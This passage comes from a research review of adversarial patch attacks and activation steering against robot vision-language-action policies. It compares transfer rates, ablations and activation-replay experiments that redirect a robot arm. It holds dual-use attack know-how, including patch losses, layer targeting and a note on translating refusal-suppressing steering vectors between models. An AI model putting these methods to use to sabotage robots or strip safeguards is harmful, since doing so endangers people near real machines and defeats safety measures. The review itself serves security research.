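The transfer results also lack a random-patch control. Xu and colleagues found that noise alone lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 11.5 points and π0's by about 5, although the effect may have been smaller in Lu and colleagues' tests because they placed patches away from the objects. Noise couldn't plausibly explain a fall in success to 5.75%, but it might explain most of the damage from the action-guided patches made on real images, which lowered the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT policies' success by 7 to 12.5 points. It might also explain much of the 6 to 8.5 point drop that UPA-RFAS caused on π0. UPA-RFAS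 was much less effective in later tests with other surrogates and victims.

### Which part of UPA-RFAS matters?

Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and retested it on the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT policies, using the surrogate trained on real robots.

| Version | Average success of the victim |
|---|---|
| Full method | 61.5% |
| Without the added noise | 62.25% |
| Without the attention loss | 62.5% |
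| Without the semantic loss | 63.5% |
| Without the feature deviation | 64% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 70.75% |
| Without either feature loss | 85.75% |

Removing both the feature deviation and the contrastive loss made the attack about as weak as the action-guided patches. This also removed the added noise, which depends on those losses, but removing the noise alone made almost no difference. Most of this attack's transfer therefore comes from displacing features. The attention and semantic losses may have no measurable effect, since the standard error of a difference is about 3.4 points with 400 trials per version.

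Without the feature losses, the attack targeted only attention and word similarity, with no loss term on the robot's actions. The ablation shows how much the feature losses matter within UPA-RFAS, but it doesn't compare them with an action loss using the same surrogate, images and random placements.

The contrastive loss was more important than the feature-deviation loss, but the mathematical argument gives the contrastive loss less support. The bound concerns the size of the displacement, whereas the contrastive loss mainly controls its direction.

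Another test suggests that differences of several percentage points may not be reliable. The victim's success rate was 71.25% when the semantic loss used only action words and 75% when it used only direction words. Both attacks were weaker than the one with no semantic loss. A poor choice of words may weaken the attack, or separately optimised patches may vary a lot in strength. Repeating the optimisation from several random starting points would help distinguish these explanations.

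### Disrupting the robot's view of its own arm

If the direction of the displacement matters, an attacker has to choose which features to disrupt. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose the features of the robot's own arm. They argue that a VLA must locate its arm in the image before it can plan a movement towards an object, and that this holds for policies with very different action heads. Action-guided patches had already come to resemble parts of a robot arm, and Xu and colleagues saw the same in their EDPA patches.

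VLA-Hijack tries to hide the real arm and make the patch look like a substitute. A suppression loss reduces the similarity between clean and patched features across the image, with extra weight on the areas the encoder attends to most. An injection loss makes the patch's features resemble those of a robot arm. As the reference for this loss, the attack alternates between the average features of a real arm in a clean image and the embeddings of words such as "robot" and "arm". Using both references at once weakened the attack, apparently because they pushed the patch towards conflicting colours.

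Fu and colleagues made one patch using the original OpenVLA and real-robot images, then tested it in simulation on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. UniVLA learns part of its action representation from videos without action labels, and CronusVLA predicts continuous movements from several frames. The table shows average failure rates, and its action-guided column is for the patch that did best overall.

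| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Best action-guided patch | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% | 40.5% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10% | 12.2% | 17.8% |
| All 12 | 13% | 16.1% | 23.5% | 21% | 63.7% |

The results behind the overall average vary widely. VLA-Hijack almost completely disabled OpenVLA but had little effect on CronusVLA. UniVLA's failure rate ranged from 17.8% on LIBERO-Goal to 100% on LIBERO-Object. OpenVLA and UniVLA both derive from Prismatic-7B, so even the strong results on UniVLA only show transfer between related models.

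A patch made in simulation on one OpenVLA version gave a similar average failure rate, 61.6% over the other 11 victims, compared with 37.5% for the best action-guided patch and 15.1% for noise. The attack also worked in the other direction. Patches made on UniVLA caused the OpenVLA versions to fail in 63% to 99.8% of trials, but CronusVLA never failed in more than about 25%.

The picture of an arm offers some support for Fu and colleagues' theory. Although it was not optimised, it did more damage on average than any of the action-guided patches made from real images. But nearly all of that advantage came from OpenVLA. On UniVLA and CronusVLA, the picture did only slightly more damage than noise. The action-guided patches made in simulation mostly did more damage than the picture.

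Fu and colleagues didn't compare VLA-Hijack with EDPA or UPA-RFAS. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* does, using patches made on LIBERO-Spatial and tested on all four suites. OpenVLA completed at most 7% of trials on any suite under any of the three attacks. On π0, average success fell from 92% to 81.5% under EDPA, 76.3% under UPA-RFAS and 21.3% under VLA-Hijack. The patches for π0 appear to have been made on π0 itself. If so, these figures measure each attack's strength and its transfer between tasks, but not between models.

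In the same experiments, adding an image of a second robot arm to the scene lowered π0's average success to 45%, a larger drop than EDPA or UPA-RFAS caused. This suggests that π0 can confuse another arm with its own. But the arm may also hide more of the scene than a small patch does, and the experiments included no control object of the same size.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers penalised UADA, Wang and colleagues' action-guided attack, for changing OpenVLA's features in the part of the image that contained the robot. As the penalty increased, the attack weakened until it was about as effective as random noise. Disrupting the arm's features therefore seems to matter even for a patch optimised on actions. However, the penalty may also have prevented other changes that helped the attack, since an encoder mixes information from different parts of the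 image.

It is also unclear whether VLA-Hijack works specifically by hiding the arm. Removing the suppression loss nearly eliminated its transfer to UniVLA, but that loss covers the whole image, and Fu and colleagues' attention maps highlight the target object as well as the arm. The defence researchers also found that the patch changed features far from the arm. Testing a version of the loss that weights every part of the image equally would show how much the focus on the arm adds to the effect of displacing features in general.

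## What decides whether an attack carries from one policy to another?

If an image acts on a policy much like a change to its activations, as Gupta and colleagues suggest for vision-language models, patches should transfer only between policies with aligned internal representations. Attacks on early visual features fit this prediction fairly well, since they transfer to policies that share the surrogate's vision encoder and usually affect other policies little more than noise does. But some patches optimised near the action output have disabled policies with different encoders and action heads. None of the studies measured how well the surrogate's and victim's representations were aligned, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

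### Patches made on the ancestor model

Pang and colleagues varied how closely the surrogate was related to the victim. Their attacker has a public vision-language model and some images with instructions, but no robot policy. The first of their two losses applies to the visual tokens that leave the projector, and part of it works like EDPA's contrastive loss. This contrastive part doesn't change if all the similarities between tokens fall by the same amount, so they also lowered the raw similarity between each token and its clean version.

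The second loss acts deeper in the language model. Pang and colleagues compare the activations at each image square with the directions the model uses to output words, to score how strongly the square's activations point towards a word such as "bowl". The patch lowers the scores of words for the target object, its attributes and its position.

The table shows OpenVLA's average success under patches made on three different surrogates. Every patch covered 5% of the image at a random position.

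| Patch | What the surrogate shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success |
|---|---|---|
| None | no surrogate | 68.75% |
| Random noise | no surrogate | 48.98% |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | A related type of image encoder | 48.73% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5 | Language backbone | 43.78% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor: both encoders and language backbone | 33.2% |

Compared with noise, the ancestor's patch removed a further 15.8 points, LLaVA's 5.2 and PaliGemma's 0.25. This is the order the alignment hypothesis predicts.

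It is less clear which shared part matters. LLaVA has the same language backbone as OpenVLA, but the first loss is computed without running the language model. A LLaVA patch made with that loss alone still lowered success to 44.58%, so most of LLaVA's small advantage over noise must come from something else. Its encoder may react to some of the same patterns as OpenVLA's, or its projector may matter, since it has to produce tokens for a similar language model. PaliGemma's encoder and one of OpenVLA's two encoders are both versions of SigLIP, yet PaliGemma's patches were no better than noise, so using the same type of encoder is evidently not enough.

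The ancestor's patches also worked on UniVLA, another of its descendants. UniVLA's success rate fell from 93.08% to 67.55% with noise and to 45.95% with the patch. Patches optimised on photographs of real robots were about as effective against both policies as patches optimised on LIBERO images.

Pang and colleagues also measured how much the patch changed OpenVLA's output on LIBERO-Spatial. Their similarity scores imply that the average movement shifted by about 0.73 units with the patch and 0.65 with noise. The success rate was 39% with the patch and 66.2% with noise, so a modestly larger error came with many more failures. The errors may have accumulated over many steps, or the patch may have pushed the arm in more harmful directions.

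### Why π0.5 resisted

The same method had almost no effect on π0.5, even though Pang and colleagues made the patches on PaliGemma-3B, the model π0.5 was actually built from, and made a separate patch for each of π0.5's two cameras. π0.5 completed 96.6% of trials without a patch, 94.6% with noise, and 92.2% to 94.1% with the feature-guided patches, including an adapted UPA-RFAS.

UADA patches, which Pang and colleagues optimised on OpenVLA's actions, did more harm to π0.5. They lowered its success to 87.7% when made from LIBERO images and to 82.9% when made from real ones. Shared ancestry doesn't explain this, since OpenVLA and π0.5 are built on different vision-language models.

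Pang and colleagues offer two reasons for π0.5's resistance. One is that its training changed so many of PaliGemma's weights that the two models now represent images differently. The other is that π0.5's repeated denoising smooths out the disturbance before it affects the robot's movement. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Tae and Lee's DRIFT attack, which made π0.5 fail almost every task despite the denoising.

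The first reason is plausible, and comparing PaliGemma's and π0.5's activations on the same images would help to test it. But displacing π0.5's visual features may do little harm even when the attacker has access to π0.5 itself. When Tae and Lee optimised EDPA directly on π0.5, it did less damage than noise. Misalignment between models can't explain that result, because the attack was optimised and tested on the same model. Pang and colleagues' result may therefore reflect π0.5's tolerance of this kind of disturbance rather than the patch's failure to transfer.

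π0 appears to be easier to attack than its successor. EDPA did more damage to π0, and DRIFT patches transferred better from π0.5 to π0 than in the other direction. In the harder direction, enlarging the patch from about 2% to 8% of the wrist image raised the share of broken tasks from 0.4% to only 8.9%. A strong result on π0 is therefore weak evidence about π0.5.

### A shared encoder

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, who are a different team from the one behind UPA-RFAS, built an attack around the encoder alone. WAMs often reuse a public encoder that compresses camera frames into latents, the numbers from which the rest of the model works. The attacker needs this encoder's weights, a few images from one task, and knowledge of how the victim combines its camera views. The patch maximises:

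displacement = average over images and latent values of | encoder(patched image) − encoder(clean image) |

The attacker never queries the victim or uses its world model or action head. Lu, Jiang and colleagues made one patch for LIBERO and another for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks. Each patch covered about 6.5% of the input. They tested the patches unchanged on two versions of DreamWAM and on Motus, which are WAMs that generate actions in other ways.

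| Benchmark | Victim | No patch | Random noise | TAPDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | FastWAM | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0% |
| LIBERO | DreamWAM, unconditional | 97.5% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| LIBERO | DreamWAM, joint | 97.7% | 86.1% | 1% |
| RoboTwin | FastWAM | 90.86% | 79.2% | 0% |
| RoboTwin | Motus | 86.62% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

Lu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this transfer to reuse of the encoder. Two models that share an encoder produce identical latents from the same input, so the alignment condition holds automatically at that layer. In the lower bound behind UPA-RFAS, the map between the two models' features would be the identity, with σ_min = 1 and no prediction error. The attacker has access to the victim's encoder but not to the rest of the model.

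When two policies share an encoder, an attack moves their latents equally far, but the robot won't necessarily fail. TAPDreamer may be so damaging because the change it causes spreads over the whole scene. Less than 1% of the squared change in activations lay outside the patch's area before the encoder's attention layer, compared with about 71% after that layer and 79% in the final latents. With random noise, the share stayed at about 1%. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues restored the attention weights to their clean values, only about a third of the change in the latents and the robot's actions remained, so attention accounts for most of the spread.

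The displacement was also nearly the same from scene to scene, with a cosine similarity between tasks of 0.971, compared with 0.371 for the clean latents. This helps explain why six images from one task were enough to disrupt all the others. In Motus, restoring the branch that models how the scene changes undid 93% to 99% of the change in actions, while restoring the branch that handles vision and language undid 10% to 27%. The disturbance can thus reach the robot's actions by different routes in different models.

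Patches from VLAs with other encoders had little effect on FastWAM. Its success rate was 75.85% under UADA and 76.55% under UPA-RFAS, compared with 81.45% under noise.

Research on driving shows that transfer depends less on the encoder. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches kept about 82% of their success rate on average when moved between three driving models. Transfer was strongest between the two models with CLIP encoders, but patches kept more than 73% of their success rate in every pairing.

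### Moving the features is not always enough

Between the encoder and the movement, a policy has many layers that an attacker could try to disturb. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, studied which of them matter in FastWAM. Its action expert gathers visual information through attention. Each image square supplies a key and a value, and the action expert supplies queries. The match between a query and a key sets how much weight the square's value receives:

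visual information received = sum over squares of (weight × value)

Suppose one square has a weight of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Changing the first square's value by 1 changes the sum by 0.9, but the same change to the second square's value changes it by only 0.1. A key can also move without any effect if it moves perpendicular to the query, because their match stays the same. For small changes, Wu, Huang and colleagues write the total effect on one query as:

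change received ≈ (1/√d) × sum of [ weight × (query · change in key) × (value − average value) ] + sum of [ weight × change in value ]

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the average uses the attention weights. The two sums can reinforce or partly cancel each other. When they partly cancel, disturbing both keys and values can do less damage than disturbing only one.

One experiment used a separate patch for each of FastWAM's 30 layers, with the same loss and amount of optimisation. Without a patch, FastWAM completed 92.4% of LIBERO-Long trials. With the patches, success ranged from 1.5% to 95.5%, depending on the layer. How far a patch displaced the keys or values was a poor guide to the damage, with correlations of 0.32 for keys and 0.53 for values. In one layer, a patch aimed only at the keys reduced success to zero, while a patch aimed at both keys and values left it at 91.5%.

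PASA-KV, the attack based on these findings, first makes a weak patch for each layer. It then picks the three layers whose patches most increase the strongest visual signals reaching the action expert. A final patch for those layers reduced the policy's success rate to 1.5%. The rate was 47.5% when the three layers were chosen by displacement, and between 25% and 86.5% for three random choices.

This supports the method more than the theory. Across all 30 layers, the selection score correlated at about 0.52 with the eventual damage, no better than the displacement of the values, although the score came from much weaker patches. How much the patch changed the robot's movements predicted the damage far better, with a rank correlation of −0.88 with the robot's success rate. Luck also affected the results, since the success rate was 63.5%, 65.5% and 5.5% when Wu, Huang and colleagues repeated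 the optimisation for one random set of layers with new random seeds.

The researchers made all these patches with white-box access to FastWAM. They also made new patches for two other policies. Success fell only from 92.4% to 87.2% for LingBot-VA, a cascaded WAM, and from 96.8% to 89.2% for Cosmos Policy, which generates actions and future states together. They conclude that WAMs differ greatly in how well they resist this attack. But these tests didn't measure transfer, because each patch was made for the policy it attacked, and Cosmos Policy was much more vulnerable in another team's experiments.

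### Transfer between unrelated designs

Liu and colleagues moved the loss almost to the end of the network. For their Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), they run FastWAM on clean and patched views of the same scene, starting from the same random noise. They compare the last activations of the action expert, just before it computes the movements. If h is the clean set of activations and h′ the patched one, they maximise either of two distances:

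relative distance = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

cosine distance = 1 − cos( angle between h and h′ )

Changing h from (1, 0) to (2, 0) gives a relative distance of 1 but a cosine distance of 0, because only the length has changed. Neither loss specifies a wrong movement, so Liu and colleagues can optimise one patch across tasks that need different movements. A displacement could still point in a direction that barely affects the movement, but few layers remain in which it could fade.

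They made the patch using LIBERO-Long scenes, where it lay beneath the object the robot had to handle and was rendered in both camera views. They then used it unchanged on four other policies. They also adapted four earlier attacks to FastWAM, using the same images, patch size and placement. The table shows average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 400 trials per figure.

| Policy | No patch | Random noise | UPA-RFAS | TAPDreamer | DRIFT | PASA-KV | OAPA, relative | OAPA, cosine |
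|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.5% | 62.25% | 48.75% | 41.5% | 40.75% | 36% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 81% | 88.5% | 56% | 76% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 74.5% | 82% | 45% | 76.25% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 66.25% | 84.75% | 55.25% | 81.25% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 49% | 74.5% | 34.75% | 72.75% | 24.25% | 26% |

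OAPA with the relative distance lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 38 points more than noise did, and π0's by 52 points more. These are large effects on policies whose designs are very different from FastWAM's. FastWAM derives from a video generator, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 derive from vision-language models.

In the same test, TAPDreamer, which attacks the encoder, lowered FastWAM's success 21 points below the level with noise, but every other policy's success stayed within four points of that level. Together with TAPDreamer's near-total success on DreamWAM, this suggests that an encoder attack needs a victim with the same encoder. The comparison isn't entirely fair to TAPDreamer, because Lu, Jiang and colleagues designed it for a fixed position in the image, and a patch lying on the table changes position and shape in the wrist camera's view as the arm moves.

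DRIFT, which disturbs the first denoising step, was the strongest earlier attack on all four victims. PASA-KV did more damage than DRIFT to FastWAM, the surrogate, but much less to the others, so strength on the surrogate didn't predict transfer. The attacks with a loss inside the action expert transferred best, which fits UADA's advantage over feature-guided patches on π0.5. UPA-RFAS is an exception, because it targets visual features and still lowered π0's success 27 points more than noise did. Its attention and semantic losses may have helped, but Liu and colleagues didn't test them separately.

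These results don't fit a strict version of the alignment hypothesis, in which alignment alone decides the outcome and a patch should therefore harm its own surrogate most. OAPA's additional effect over noise was larger on all four victims than on its surrogate, FastWAM. This comparison is imperfect because noise had already disrupted many of FastWAM's trials, leaving fewer for the patch to disrupt. The policies may also be partly aligned despite their different origins, but nobody has measured this.

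The patch likely transferred because all five policies had learned the same LIBERO tasks. Each has to find the same objects and move a similar arm towards them. A patch that interferes with this may work on several policies even if their activations use different coordinates, just as attacks on digit classifiers transferred when models shared decision boundaries. A loss computed near the movement output could favour such patches because it rewards changes that persist through most of the network. Testing the patch on policies trained with other robots and tasks would help check this inference.

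Transfer to new tasks was uneven too. On LIBERO-Object, which Liu and colleagues didn't use to make the patch, Cosmos Policy's success rate was 100% with noise and 8% with OAPA's relative version. On LIBERO-Spatial, the rates were closer, at 89% and 82%.

### Size and position can matter as much as the loss

The same attack can look weak in one paper and strong in another. Wu, Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both attacked FastWAM on LIBERO-Long, using separately trained versions of the policy. Their success rates without a patch were nearly equal:

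| Attack | In the tests of Wu, Huang and colleagues | In the tests of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 92.4% | 93% |
| UPA-RFAS | 90.8% | 19% |
| DRIFT | 53% | 11% |
| PASA-KV | 0% | 19% |

In the first set of tests, PASA-KV's patch was fixed near the edge of one camera's image, away from the objects, and the other attacks had their own sizes and positions. In the second set, every patch lay beneath the object, in view of both cameras. Noise alone reduced success to 42% there, so much of UPA-RFAS's apparent improvement came from the placement. The adaptations also differ, and each team's attack did best in that team's tests.

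Studies disagree about how well Cosmos Policy resists patch attacks, probably partly because the patch was visible in more of the input in some tests than in others. Wu, Huang and colleagues found the policy resistant to a patch covering about 5% of one camera's view. In a separate test, they added a patch to more and more of the input and measured how much the policy's actions changed. The change rose from 0.131 with the patch in one frame from the main camera to 0.326 with four, and to 0.649 with four frames from both cameras. OAPA's patch appears in both cameras' views, and it reduced Cosmos Policy's success rate to about 40%.

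A small change in patch size can also decide whether an attack works. TAPDreamer left FastWAM with a 65.6% success rate when the patch covered 3.35% of the input, but only 3.85% when it covered 3.96%. Random noise had almost the same effect at both sizes. Tae and Lee found a similar threshold when they limited how much DRIFT could change the patch's colours. Below one limit, the attack made π0 fail at most 8.2% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. When they doubled that limit, it made π0 fail 97% of them. A patch that barely works on the surrogate could therefore fail on a slightly different victim, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that two policies have unrelated weaknesses.

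Moving a patch can make it fail even on the same model. When Lu, Jiang et al. moved a finished TAPDreamer patch from one corner of the image to each of the other three, FastWAM's success rate rose from zero to at least 93.5%. New patches optimised for those corners still reduced it to zero. Pang et al. and Liu et al. varied the patch's appearance or position during optimisation, which may help it work across different models as well as different scenes.

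### Does it help that any failure counts?

Robot patches may also transfer more easily than image jailbreaks because a jailbreak has to produce one kind of answer, while a patch can succeed by making the robot miss the object in any direction. Suppose a patch pushes the arm of a robot running an unfamiliar policy in a random direction in three-dimensional space. Only 5% of directions lie within 26 degrees of the one a targeted attacker wants, but many of the others could still make the gripper miss.

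This explanation is an inference, because no study has compared the two goals on robots while recording whether the victim made the intended movement. Fu and colleagues came closest when they tested patches made for one version of OpenVLA on 11 other policies. The best targeted patch, TMA, caused failure in 32.2% of trials, not far below UADA's 37.5%. But they recorded only whether the task failed, not whether the arm made the movement TMA was meant to cause.

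The targeted attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* steers a robot towards a chosen action, but it doesn't fill this gap because the attacker needs either the victim policy's gradients or repeated access to its action outputs.

Attacks with a specific goal can transfer, as Nie and colleagues showed on commercial models and Han and colleagues showed on web agents. Robots can also withstand some disturbances. π0.5 tolerated noise, and FastWAM tolerated several patches that considerably displaced its internal features. An untargeted patch must disturb something the policy uses, and must do so for long enough to ruin the task.

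Its effect may also be less random than in the example. TAPDreamer has no target action, yet in FastWAM it consistently suppressed lifting, pushed the arm downwards and tended to open the gripper. Lu, Jiang and colleagues could explain 78.2% of the variation in the arm's disturbed commands by mixing each normal command with one fixed command. If the same bias appeared in DreamWAM and Motus, an attacker might be able to predict how a patch would move an unfamiliar robot, instead of only making it fail.

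## What can be done to a robot by changing its activations directly?

Changing a robot policy's activations can make the robot fail or, in some policies, carry out a different task. In the strongest demonstration, researchers overwrote part of π0.5's activations with ones recorded during another task, and the policy almost always made the other task's movements. However, anyone with the access to do this could usually change the robot's commands directly. Nobody appears to have tested whether a change that works on one policy also works on another.

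Most of the evidence comes from work meant to make robots more reliable, but it is still relevant to attacks because an attacker would change activations in the same way for a different purpose.

### Adding a vector at every control step

The basic operation, activation steering, adds a vector to the activations at one layer each time the policy runs:

new h = h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The weights, the camera image and the instruction stay as they were. To find v, researchers run the policy on a task many times, record h, and compare the trials that succeeded with those that failed:

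v = average h in successful trials − average h in failed trials

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, steering moves an activation of (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), which is closer to the successful average.

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried both this difference and the weights of a linear classifier as v. They trained the classifier to distinguish successful from failed trials by their activations. They needed at most 20 recorded trials per task. In π0.5, they steered one action token in every layer of the action expert, only at the last denoising step, and kept the added vector to at most a fifth of the activation's length.

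Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, rescaled the activations at one layer of the action expert instead of adding a vector:

new h = (1 − β)h + βCh

The matrix C preserves directions that are prominent in successful trials but not in failed ones, and shrinks the others. If C shrinks a direction to 0.2 of its size and β is 0.5, that direction has 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of its original size in the new activations.

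In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) compared world action models' activations on clean inputs with their activations on disturbed ones, such as noisy camera images, and added the difference to the models' activations.

| Work | Policy | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
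| Lei and colleagues | π0.5 | 15 LIBERO tasks with altered scenes | 44.4% | 66.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | Cosmos Policy | 8 LIBERO tasks with altered scenes | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Miao and colleagues | π0.5, partly trained | LIBERO-Long | 43% | 80% |
| Miao and colleagues | GR00T N1.5 | 7 kitchen tasks | 59% | 75% |
| Hong and colleagues | Cosmos Policy | 5 LIBERO-Long tasks, noisy camera | 26.7% | 67.3% |
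| Hong and colleagues | LingBot-VA | 5 LIBERO-Long tasks, noisy camera | 59% | 38% |

The direction of the vector matters, since a random vector left π0.5's success rate at 44% in tests by Lei and colleagues. They also raised π0.5's success rate on two real-robot tasks from 18% to 38%, with 50 trials per task in each condition.

The benefit depends heavily on the method and the policy. Simply adding the average difference raised success to 62.6% in Lei and colleagues' tests, but it added only about 4 points in Miao and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Long. LingBot-VA got worse. Hong and colleagues had predicted LingBot-VA would be hard to steer, because its activations for clean and disturbed inputs hardly separated along any small set of directions, while those of Cosmos Policy separated clearly.

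### How much harm could the same operation do?

In the two-number example, subtracting αv instead of adding it moves the activation to (0, 2.5), further from the successful average. Lei and colleagues saw steering make a policy worse. They tried one direction first and switched to the opposite one if success fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

But an attacker couldn't rely on the classifier to choose the harmful direction. On six of the 15 simulated tasks, Lei and colleagues settled on the direction that their classifier associated with failure. A pattern in the activations can predict failure without causing it, so an attacker would have to test the vector on the policy.

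Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured what happens when steering is too strong. They built on *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which linked directions in a VLA's activations to concepts such as speed. They chose ten neurons in OpenVLA's language-model backbone, mostly in its later layers. Each neuron contributes a fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

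contribution = sum over neurons of (activity × the neuron's vector)

Holding a neuron's activity at a constant value adds a multiple of its vector. At the strongest setting, OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO fell from 71.4% to 27.4% when the aim was to raise the arm, and to below 2% when the aim was to speed it up.

Changing the activations ruined the tasks without reliably producing the intended movement. The arm's average height fell in all four suites, and its average speed rose in only two. The main comparison has no run that changes ten random neurons, so the damage may have little to do with what the chosen neurons represent. On another set of simulated tasks, the arm's speed rose from 16.9 to 25.2 centimetres per second, while success fell from 40% to 14.9%. A speed increase of that size could matter for people or objects near a real arm.

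Babu and colleagues then used controllers that adjusted the steering strength during each trial. Average success on LIBERO recovered to between 71% and 76%, largely because the controllers steered very little. Average height and speed stayed within 4% of normal in every suite.

Other attempts at precise control have also failed. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a test of whether steering neurons in π0.5 could draw a real two-armed robot towards either red or yellow chips. Over ten trials per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, and naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

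Steering had a more precise effect on a navigation model. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studied AwareVLN, which guides a robot along a described route and sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. It wrote out its reasoning in 12% of decisions with its usual camera and 3% with a fisheye camera. Adding a vector to the activations at one layer raised the rate to between 20% and 100%, depending on the vector's strength, while random vectors never raised it above 3%.

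In real-world trials, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4% with the same vector. The second figure includes both the robot's unaided successes and its successes after an operator judged that it was failing and switched on the steering. In some of those cases, the robot might have recovered with any second chance. Subtracting the vector would presumably suppress the model's reasoning, but Makowski and colleagues didn't test this.

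Making a policy fail takes much less care than controlling it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, set the output of one layer at a time to zero. Zeroing any one of the layers they chose reduced success to zero for two VLAs, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but SmolVLA kept most of its success on three of the four LIBERO suites.

### Making a robot replay another task

Grant and colleagues also tested whether activations recorded during one task could make a robot perform that task when it was given a different one. They recorded a policy's activations while it completed task A. They then gave it task B, which had a different scene and instruction, and overwrote the activations in two late layers with the recorded ones at every control step.

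| Policy | Movements closer to task A than to task B | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0% |

Chance on the first measure is about 50%, so for GR00T and SmolVLA, the change made the robot fail at task B without consistently making it do task A. Within SmolVLA's overall result, overwriting the action expert redirected the movements 78.6% of the time, while overwriting the vision-language part mostly made the robot stall.

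The measure also leaves out steps where the movement resembled both tasks about equally. These made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA but only 0.3% for π0.5, so the π0.5 result is much more reliable.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The two tasks were to put a plush toy in a bowl and to stack one block on another. When the instruction named the toy, activations from the stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in all 26 trials. When the instruction named the blocks, activations from the toy task made it move the toy in 18 of 26 trials. Random changes of the same size to the activations produced the wrong task in 1 of 48 trials, and the unmodified policy never did the wrong task. In these trials they also reused the random noise from which π0.5 had generated the recorded movements, which may have made the replay more exact.

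They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there. The recorded activations had directed the arm to a fixed place rather than to the object. A robot in this state would be dangerous because it would no longer respond properly to what its camera showed.

### Would a steering vector work on another policy?

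Activation changes copied from one model to another rarely worked when the models were trained separately, but did work between language models fine-tuned from the same starting model. A steering vector might therefore work across two fine-tuned versions of one VLA but not across different VLAs such as OpenVLA and π0.5. No published work appears to test either prediction on robot policies.

Lei and colleagues write that RoboIRS transfers to Cosmos Policy, but they trained new classifiers for that policy and steered it in a different place. The method therefore transferred without the original steering vectors having to work on the new policy.

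An experiment in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to a test of transfer. It compared π0.5 before and after a round of reinforcement learning and measured how the training had shifted the activations. Adding half of this shift to the earlier version raised its success rate on LIBERO-Goal from 82.8% to 88.2%, half the gain from training. Adding twice the shift lowered the success rate to 73.2%. The two versions evidently share much of their internal geometry, but the shift was calculated partly from the policy that received it, so the experiment didn't test transfer to an unseen model.

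Steering vectors may also fail to transfer within a single policy. When Lei and colleagues took a vector from one altered version of a bowl-and-plate task and applied it to another, success rose from 62% to 86%. When they did the same with a soup-and-basket task, success fell from 59.3% without steering to 46%. The robot had confused the soup with butter in the first version and with salad dressing in the second, so the vector probably corrected a mistake specific to the first.

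Miao and colleagues found that a matrix from one task often helped on another, especially when the two tasks' failures had similar activations. But on the task of closing a fridge, even the second-best matrix from another task lowered success by 20 points.

Language-model researchers handle the mismatch between models by translating the steering vector with a fitted map. *PRISM* (2026) does this between a smaller and a larger model from the same family. According to *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), steering vectors can transfer between models whose output vocabularies have similar geometric orientations, even if they differ in width.

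*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a way to steer one model with a second model's steering vector without translating the vector itself. The researchers map the first model's activations into the second model's space, apply the vector there, and map the resulting change back. In tests on suppressing refusals, their maps worked better than the alternatives, sometimes by a large margin. Translating a vector can also work between model families. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that a flattery vector found in Llama had a very similar effect in Qwen after translation.

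*Viscot-steer* (2026) extends vector translation to vision-language models of different widths, a setting closer to VLAs. In a robot policy, the vector might also have to match a particular denoising step or action token, and a policy like LingBot-VA may have no clear direction for it to match.

Translation may not be worth the effort for an attacker who can record the victim's activations and run the robot, because that attacker could fit a new vector on the victim from about 20 trials. Translation would help mainly if the attacker could read the victim's activations but couldn't collect successful and failed trials.

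### What does access to the activations add?

Steering requires much deeper access than placing a patch in view. The attacker has to add code to the program that runs the policy, which usually means compromising the robot's computer or a server that controls it.

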